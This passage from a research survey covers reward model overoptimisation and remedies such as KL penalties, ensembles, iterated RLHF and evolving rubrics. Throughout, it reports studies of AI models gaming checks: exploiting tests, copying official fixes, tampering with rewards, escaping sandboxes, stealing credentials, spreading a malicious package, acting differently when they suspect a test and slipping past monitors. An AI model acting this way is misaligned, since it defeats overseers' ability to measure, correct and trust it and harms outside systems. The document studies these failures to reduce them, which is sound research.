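$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In the simplified model, the true scores of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot raise the limit. Additional data also help less and less. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second part of the limit by only 37%.

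To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but √M explained only 80%. The experiments selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, and no human judged the results.

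Early stopping is the obvious remedy, and in the worked example it would keep almost all of the benefit. Knowing when to stop requires a reference score besides the proxy, but developers don't need to check it constantly. If the reference score peaks at a consistent KL divergence, as it did for the two policies of different sizes, they can locate the peak in one run and stop similar runs there. They would have to locate it again after changing the algorithm or the reward model.

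### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the answers that the reward model can score reliably. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked no better than early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The penalty protects much less if a few errors are very large. Suppose the exploit in the worked example has a proxy score of 30 instead of 3. The best penalty now raises the true value only from 0.60 to 0.613. With a weaker penalty of β = 5 (λ = 0.2), exploits make up 26% of the answers and the true value is 0.48, which is worse than with no training.

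In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Scores are heavy-tailed when their extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay.

When proxy scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while hardly changing the answers that users see. If one in t² of the starting policy's answers has a proxy score above t, a new policy can copy the starting policy almost all the time but give answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy score. For t = 1,000, the new policy behaves differently 1% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.08. For t = 100,000, it behaves differently 0.01% of the time and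 the divergence is 0.001. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10, however large t is.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Current reward models also seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of random and model-written texts with two reward models, based on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then searched for texts that the larger one overrated. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

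If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It also fails in the worked example, where the largest error belongs to a worthless answer. Capping the scores rules out the heavy-tailed problem but not ordinary overoptimisation. In the original example, no score exceeds 3, and the true value still falls to 0.17.

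Ackermann and colleagues measured how much a penalty helps against an AI judge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and had another model of the same size grade its answers from 1 to 5. The judge could see the correct answer, but the trained model learned to confuse it, for instance by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

| Training | Correct answers on new problems |
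|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| AI judge, no penalty | 1.9% |
| AI judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| AI judge, gradient regularisation | 67.8% |
| Exact answer check, no penalty | 72.9% |

The team's own method, gradient regularisation, penalises large gradients instead of distance from the starting model. The idea is that an exploit is often a sharp peak in the score, where a small change to the answer would lose most of it. A broad region of overrated answers would not trigger the penalty, and the team acknowledge that their method could even favour one. Replacing the judge with an exact check still gave a better result than gradient regularisation.

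### Ensembles of reward models

A single reward model's score doesn't show when it is wrong about an unfamiliar answer. If several reward models score the answer, their scores may differ, and training can take that difference into account. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose two of the five give the exploit a 3, the other three give it a 0, and all five give good answers a 1.

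| Rule | Score for the exploit | Score for a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 1.2 | 1 |
| Lowest of the five | 0 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.12 | 1 |

The exploit still scores well under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, much smaller proxies and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs the team flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

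Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably lowering the final score. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably.

An ensemble helps only with errors that its members do not share. If all five models had given the exploit a score of 3, every rule in the table would also have given it a 3. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to share any mistakes in them, even if their random seeds differ.

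### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by testing how often it picks the better answer in a fixed set of pairs. In the worked example, the evaluator scores the worse answer higher in only 0.12% of pairs drawn from the starting policy, those that contain an exploit and a good answer. By λ = 4, such pairs make up 28% of the total. An evaluator that chose wrongly at random in 20% of pairs would score far worse on the test, but on average it would still push the policy towards good answers.

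*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether a judge's accuracy on a fixed set predicts its usefulness in training. The judges are language models that read two stories and name the better one. "Answer-Only" judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges were trained with GRPO and write out their reasoning first.

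The experiment had three stages:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model, called Gold, learned from 21,000 pairs of human-written stories on Reddit which one had received more votes. On new pairs it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.
2. Gold relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels.
3. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt and learned from a judge's verdicts through online DPO.

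Every tenth step, the team compared the policy's stories with others and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. Gold and each training judge had separate rating scales, so only differences within the same scale are meaningful.

On the fixed test, Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size. But in training, the Answer-Only judges produced the policy with the higher peak Gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

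| Policy size (billions of parameters) | Judge size (billions of parameters) | Answer-Only lead in peak Gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Averaging each run's five best ratings instead of taking the peak gave the same seven-to-one result. In five settings the interval is entirely above zero, but the intervals cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

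The ratings over time show overoptimisation. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a Thinking judge of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1971 between steps 320 and 460, while the Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the later version would win 72% of comparisons with the earlier one under the training judge, but only 15% under Gold. At step 460, the policy's Gold rating was also below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf Thinking judge. Ten steps earlier it had been ahead by 577 to 414, so single ratings are noisy. Across all eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run with Thinking judges, and 60 with Answer-Only judges.

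Training the judge for longer could also make the policy worse. One Thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. Making the judge larger usually helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. With Thinking judges, larger policies peaked sooner, at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that policies of different sizes peaked at similar points, but measured KL divergence instead of training steps.

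In a separate test with an Answer-Only judge, the weakest of the five DPO penalties tried, 0.002, gave the highest Gold rating. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model too close to its starting point to benefit from a useful judge.

Raychev and colleagues caution that their results depend on Gold. Gold learned from votes on human stories, and its agreement with those votes is weak evidence that it can judge the stories of a heavily trained model. It is also an Answer-Only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the others, so it and the other Answer-Only judges may share preferences unrelated to good writing. Finally, the two kinds of judge differ both in how they were trained and in whether they reason, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

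No human judged the stories, but the team used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies in two of the settings. It chose the Answer-Only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one of those settings, 94% of the best Answer-Only policy's stories began with the same line.

The result is therefore good evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can fail to predict how useful it is for training, at least when usefulness is measured by the model that supplied the labels. It is weak evidence that judges should not reason before they answer. Version 12 of Meta's chat model may show the same gap in a product, since reward models strongly preferred it but users engaged with it less deeply.

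### Unit tests and other automatic checks

A program that runs tests is a fixed evaluator that gives the same score to many different behaviours, even though it seems safer than a learned judge because writing style cannot affect its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups automatic checkers with learned reward models and AI judges for this reason. The score for a coding task usually comes from running tests on the finished files (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026), so a model that looks up the official fix can score as high as one that finds the bug.

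When answers are scored only as pass or fail, an exploit that passes scores 1, the same as a real solution, so exponential reweighting makes both more common and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. On an easy task, where the model starts with real solutions 50% of the time and exploits 0.1%, almost all passing answers remain real. On a hard task, it might start with real solutions 1% of the time and exploits 4%. After long training it passes every time, but only 20% of its passing answers are real. Ordinary sampled updates can lower that share further, because they favour the more common of two equally scored answers. Harder tasks may therefore need better tests as well as more of them.

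Cases are well documented in both testing and training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o3. The model exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Across all of RE-Bench, this behaviour was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder.

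*Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to put strings of increasingly complicated code into its actions. These overwhelmed the AI model that did part of the checking, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a style check fixed the problem. At Cursor, the model that had recovered deleted code from a cache also decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found both tricks with AI tools that monitor the agent's work.

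*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in training and evaluation. In a training environment, a model copied the required code from a folder left over from an earlier build. In another run, on a public benchmark task, a model used the version-control system Git to display the official fix and then applied it. The developers removed the Git history that revealed fixes, along with leftover builds and duplicate source folders. They also restored the test files before scoring so that changes to the tests could not affect the result.

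Some of these flaws can be detected before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker, which means attacking it with deliberately wrong answers. This can reveal, for instance, a checker that accepts a printed message as proof that the code works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looks for wrong patches that pass a task's tests, then has language models write new tests to block them. However, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct patch. Training on such tests would penalise correct solutions, so the audit counts a repair only if, when run, it accepts the correct patch and rejects the exploit.

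Cleaning up the environment cannot remove every shortcut, because some depend on how the model searches for information. *The Verification Horizon* therefore adds a monitor that checks the model's steps during training and corrects the reward when a success seems to depend on a shortcut. The monitor catches behaviour that leaves no trace in the finished files. But its output now affects the reward, so training also favours any shortcut that the monitor misses.

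## What the model learns about its evaluator

Suppose a model trains on programming tasks and a checker runs tests on its finished code. The model could learn to fix bugs. It could instead learn a specific exploit, such as ending the program before the tests run, or it could learn to find out what the checker rewards and do that, whatever it is.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call that last habit reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (their word for an evaluator) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the early exit works, all three habits pass the tests. They lead to different behaviour when something changes:

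| New situation | Model that learned to fix bugs | Model that learned to exit early | Reward-seeking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early exit no longer works | Fixes the bug | Exits early and fails | Fixes the bug or looks for another weakness |
| The checker gives extra points for long comments | Fixes the bug | Exits early | Adds long comments |
| Nothing scores the result | Fixes the bug | Exits early | Hard to predict |

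Passing scores alone can't distinguish a model that learned to fix bugs from one that learned to exit early or one that learned to seek reward. More varied tasks would expose the early exit, because it fails wherever the developers have blocked it. They may not expose reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards scores well on every task. If the tests are sound, that model may even write the same code as the one that learned to fix bugs.

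A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it is following the user or the grader. The blog version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a model for a random odd number when a stray block of metadata showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But models can also act on such beliefs without writing them down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

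### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a measure that doesn't depend on written reasoning. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world. There, the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite.
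2. One copy of the tested model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks.
4. The difference in how often they use a given style shows which authority they follow.

The second authority is necessary because a model that tries to please users might treat the grader's preferences as the users' own. The team used three authorities besides the grader: users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. Swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the grader-pleasing model's use of one style by 81 percentage points. The method worked less well on the user-pleasing model, which slightly favored the grader's preferences on three of four tests.

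They then applied it to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed much less between checkpoints.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version, the two preferences were swapped.

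| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the columns is more informative than the rates. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

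Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the change, including the obvious one that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. But the rise was clear on only two of their four main programming tests, and results on the other two were mixed. All four checkpoints come from one run, so the experiment can't show which part of the training was responsible.

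In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checked answers. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The average shift towards the grader on one style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. How much reward-seeking a run produces seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

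### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common even if the evaluator never looks at it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

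$$\text{change in the trait's frequency} = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more probability than the rest. (Traits measured inside the network need a second term, because an update can change how the network represents them.)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question sound confident, and 75% of these are right, compared with 40% of the others. An update that makes right answers 1.2 times as probable relative to wrong ones raises the share of confident answers from 20% to 21%. If this training continues until every answer is right, 32% will sound confident, although the evaluator checked only whether answers were right.

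Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. With four options, a model that can't do the arithmetic scores 25% by guessing, and following suggestions that are right half the time doubles that score. The equation closely tracked the measured change.

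The same reasoning can apply to reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

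Training in a variety of environments could favor reward-seeking over narrower exploits. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy increases its weight by 1%. An exploit that works in only one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, which works in all of them. If the run uses only that environment, both strategies grow by a factor of about 21,000, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the run is divided equally among ten environments, the exploit is rewarded in only 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reward-seeking still grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends with nearly eight times the weight of the exploit.

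*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a more detailed toy model. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. The boundary between the conditions where it does and doesn't become dominant is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Doing the task as intended works across environments, as reward-seeking does, so variety should favour both. The two strategies score differently only where an evaluator is flawed, and there reward-seeking scores higher. So which one the model learns probably depends on how many of the environments contain flaws, as well as how varied the environments are.

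Good traits can also generalize. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health.

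### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to hack their rewards. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

Anthropic followed this with a larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the result a plausible picture of a real training run in which nobody had worked to prevent reward hacking.

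The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned more than the hacks. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was visible and misbehaviour offered no reward. The team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and others, in which a model trained to write insecure code became immoral in general and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist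 plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by adding a visible grader and a prompt saying it would be graded.

Reward-seeking predicts that pattern. The pattern also means that a test without a grader would miss most of the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may arise because training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and the model can then apply this lesson to other evaluators.

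The most direct remedy is to remove the flaws. The Japanese outlet ITmedia reports in *Anthropic strengthens safety measures after Claude's "deviations"* (2026) that Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026 after signs of reward hacking. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. More than 10% of them had problems such as hackable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings.

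Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is to state in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to ignore what developers want. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial solution that can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

Changing the model's general beliefs about reward hacking seems to work less well. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by exiting early or copying the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent the hacking from leading to other misbehaviour.

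### Persistence as an alternative explanation

A model may also cause harm because it keeps trying to finish its task. Anthropic favours this explanation in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

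Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the environments may not have rewarded it directly. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning.

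A merely persistent model should keep going whether or not it sees a grader, while a reward-seeking one should change its behavior when the grader changes. Persistence alone therefore can't easily explain the behavior of Hacker-Opus or the late o3 checkpoint. The incidents are harder to classify, because finding the hidden piece of information was both the task and the measure of success.

The experimental setup may also explain some of the results. Qi and colleagues chose environments because they were hackable, so their model probably cheated more in training than an ordinary one would. Telling a model that it will be graded may also imply that it should put the grade first. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and such training might have weakened the effect or only taught the model when to hide it.

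### When a model recognises a test

An evaluation is meant to show how a model behaves when nobody is checking. If the model recognises the test, the result may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being checked. OpenAI notes that test recognition has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. This is one reason they changed beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

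A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a leading AI model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Suppose two checkpoints always behave well when they recognise a test. The first recognises half of its tests and cheats on 10% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests. The second recognises 96% of its tests and cheats on 50% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests. The first will cheat in 5% of the evaluation and the second in 2%, so a developer who compares these results will choose the second, which cheats five times as often in real use. Repeating this choice in a training loop favours models that are better at recognising tests.

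A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. But the more often a model suspects a test, the less a good result proves. The same doubt applies to low rates of cheating on benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a 25-scenario test. These rates are encouraging, but they would be more informative with a measure of how often each model suspected a test.

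Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

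Developers can also monitor a model's actions and reasoning while it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Penalising what a monitor flags during training can make the monitor less informative, as with any other detector.

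## Updating the evaluator as the model changes

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. Training then moves the policy towards answers unlike any the reward model has seen, and the reward model has to score those too. In the worked example of a fixed evaluator, about 460 of 1,000 pairs of answers from the policy trained to λ = 3 pair an exploit with a good answer. Finding that many in the starting policy's answers would take nearly 400,000 pairs.

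Developers can therefore learn far more about the exploit by collecting new comparisons from the trained policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces this approach to Bai and others at Anthropic. In 2022, Bai's team found that reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers and attributed this to a shortage of such answers in the data, so they regularly collected fresh comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the policy. Nie and colleagues have since measured how reward models age at Meta.

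### Iterated RLHF

Each round of iterated RLHF repeats the standard recipe with the latest policy:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. People, or a reference model standing in for them, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. A new reward model learns from the combined data.
5. Developers choose which of the reward models trained so far will supply the score.
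6. A policy trains against that score, starting from the base model or from a later checkpoint.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 can each be done in more than one way, and Wolf and colleagues tested the main options. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. They used a reference model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the reference model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

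| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Using everything worked best |
| Reward model | The latest; the mean score of all; the lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights | Combining models added little at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | The base model; the last policy; a blend of the two | The base model was the most robust |

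When the team did not retrain the evaluator, the reference score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the team restarted the policy from the base model each round, the score stayed positive by round four, regardless of which data it used.

Fresh data and additional data both seem to have helped. A reward model trained only on the latest round had 1,000 comparisons every time, yet it did much better in round four than in round one, so the improvement must come from which version of the model wrote the answers. The sampled and pooled datasets covered the same rounds, but the pooled one grew to 4,000 comparisons and gave better results. Quantity may matter unusually much at this scale, since 1,000 comparisons is below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. With pooling, however, training the reward model takes more compute every round.

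Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. By the fourth round, using either the mean or the lowest score from models with 160 million parameters came close to the results of pooling.

For the starting policy, the blend averages network weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

θ_{k−1} is the weights of the policy at the end of round k − 1. Setting η to 0 restarts each round from the base model, and setting it to 1 continues from the last policy. When training continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average reference score never rose above zero in the next two, even though the reward model kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to find better answers. Blending the two sets of weights gave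 steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

Restarting from the base model avoids inherited damage but also discards useful training. The new policy gets only one thing from its predecessors, a reward model whose training data includes their answers.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The team also compared the full distributions of proxy and reference scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers in the reward model's data, and they diverged fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore let the policy improve further, but each new reward model eventually became outdated.

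### A game between the policy and the evaluator

If developers update the evaluator often enough, the rounds merge into a game. The policy finds answers that the evaluator overrates, and those answers become the evaluator's next training data. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a minimax problem. In simplified form, with φ for the evaluator's parameters and L for its loss on an answer, it is

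$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[L(\phi;\,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The evaluator is trained to reduce its loss on the policy's answers. The policy is trained to produce answers where that loss is high, without moving too far from the reference model.

In practice, developers train the policy to raise its score, not to make the evaluator fail. Wang and colleagues prove that a small step towards a higher score also increases the evaluator's loss if the step leads to answers with larger scoring errors, the loss is sensitive to those errors, and the KL term does not outweigh the effect. These conditions roughly describe a policy that has begun to overoptimise. The result covers only one small step and does not show that the game between policy and evaluator converges.

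In the worked example, suppose people compare answers from the policy at λ = 3, and the new reward model learns to score the exploit 0 instead of 3. A fresh run from the starting policy to λ = 3 then produces good answers 97% of the time, compared with a peak of 85% under the old reward model.

### Reward models that label their own data

The evaluator improves in that example because people recognise the exploit as worthless. Two methods from 2026 try to do without new labels.

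SAVE, a method by Wang and colleagues, gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. Answers that score above the prediction serve as good examples and those below it as bad ones, and the reward model learns to widen the gap between the two groups' scores. Early in training, the method leaves out answers that score close to the prediction because their labels are the least certain.

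SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% when a 4-billion-parameter policy supplied the answers. With the policy frozen, accuracy reached 76.5%, so more than half of this small gain depended on the policy changing. Further training on stored preference data gave 76.4%.

Labels of this kind can't correct an error that the reward model makes confidently. At λ = 3 in the worked example, the average proxy score is 1.77, while exploits score 3 and good answers score 1, so SAVE would treat exploits as good examples and good answers as bad ones. SAVE can help only where the reward model's existing judgements are mostly right.

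In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, a method that also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the policy's network as it processes an answer. They found that these states are more alike for two answers with the same human preference label than for two with different labels, so the states carry some information about quality. R2M trains only the small part of the reward model that combines the hidden states with its usual input. It trains on pairs made up of the answers that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest in each group.

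The table shows win rates for policies trained with GRPO. The chat results, adjusted for answer length, are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, and the summary results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Final layer updated, no hidden states | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

On summaries, updating the final layer from the reward model's own labels did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Adding the hidden states helped there, but only after training. On one preference test, adding them lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 69.2% before the new parts were trained, and raised it to 78.6% afterward.

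Wang and colleagues also ran R2M and found smaller gains. With the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, they report an improvement over GRPO of 1.1 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with the 3.1 reported by Huang and colleagues. Wang's team used a smaller reward model and a different judge, so this was not an exact replication. They also tested R2M's pair selection alone, without hidden states, and the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. Their explanation is that when the highest- and lowest-scoring answers are equally good, the reward model still has to learn a difference between them and may learn a superficial one.

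### Changing the criteria or the critic

For creative writing and role-play, developers often have a language model score answers against written criteria. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both the criteria and the scoring rules change during training. Every five updates, an AI designer examines recent answers and their scores, identifies a weakness in the scoring and proposes several fixes. The system tests each fix by rescoring those answers, and adopts the best one only if it corrects the problem without making useful scores worse.

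The scoring rule can matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a story scores 9 out of 10 on four criteria and 2 on a new one for unsupported statistics. Its average is still 7.6, so the policy loses little reward by inventing statistics. A rule that deducts a large amount for unsupported statistics would lower the score much more.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 27-billion-parameter scoring model. Training with fixed criteria raised the writing score from 54.9 to 56.3 but lowered the role-play score from 60.9 to 59.9. Training with EvoRS raised the writing score to 57.0 and the role-play score to 65.7. The share of written answers with known reward-hacking patterns was 7.7% before training. It rose to 13.8% with fixed criteria and fell to 6.5% with EvoRS. When the system could change the criteria but not the scoring rules, the role-play score reached only 61.2.

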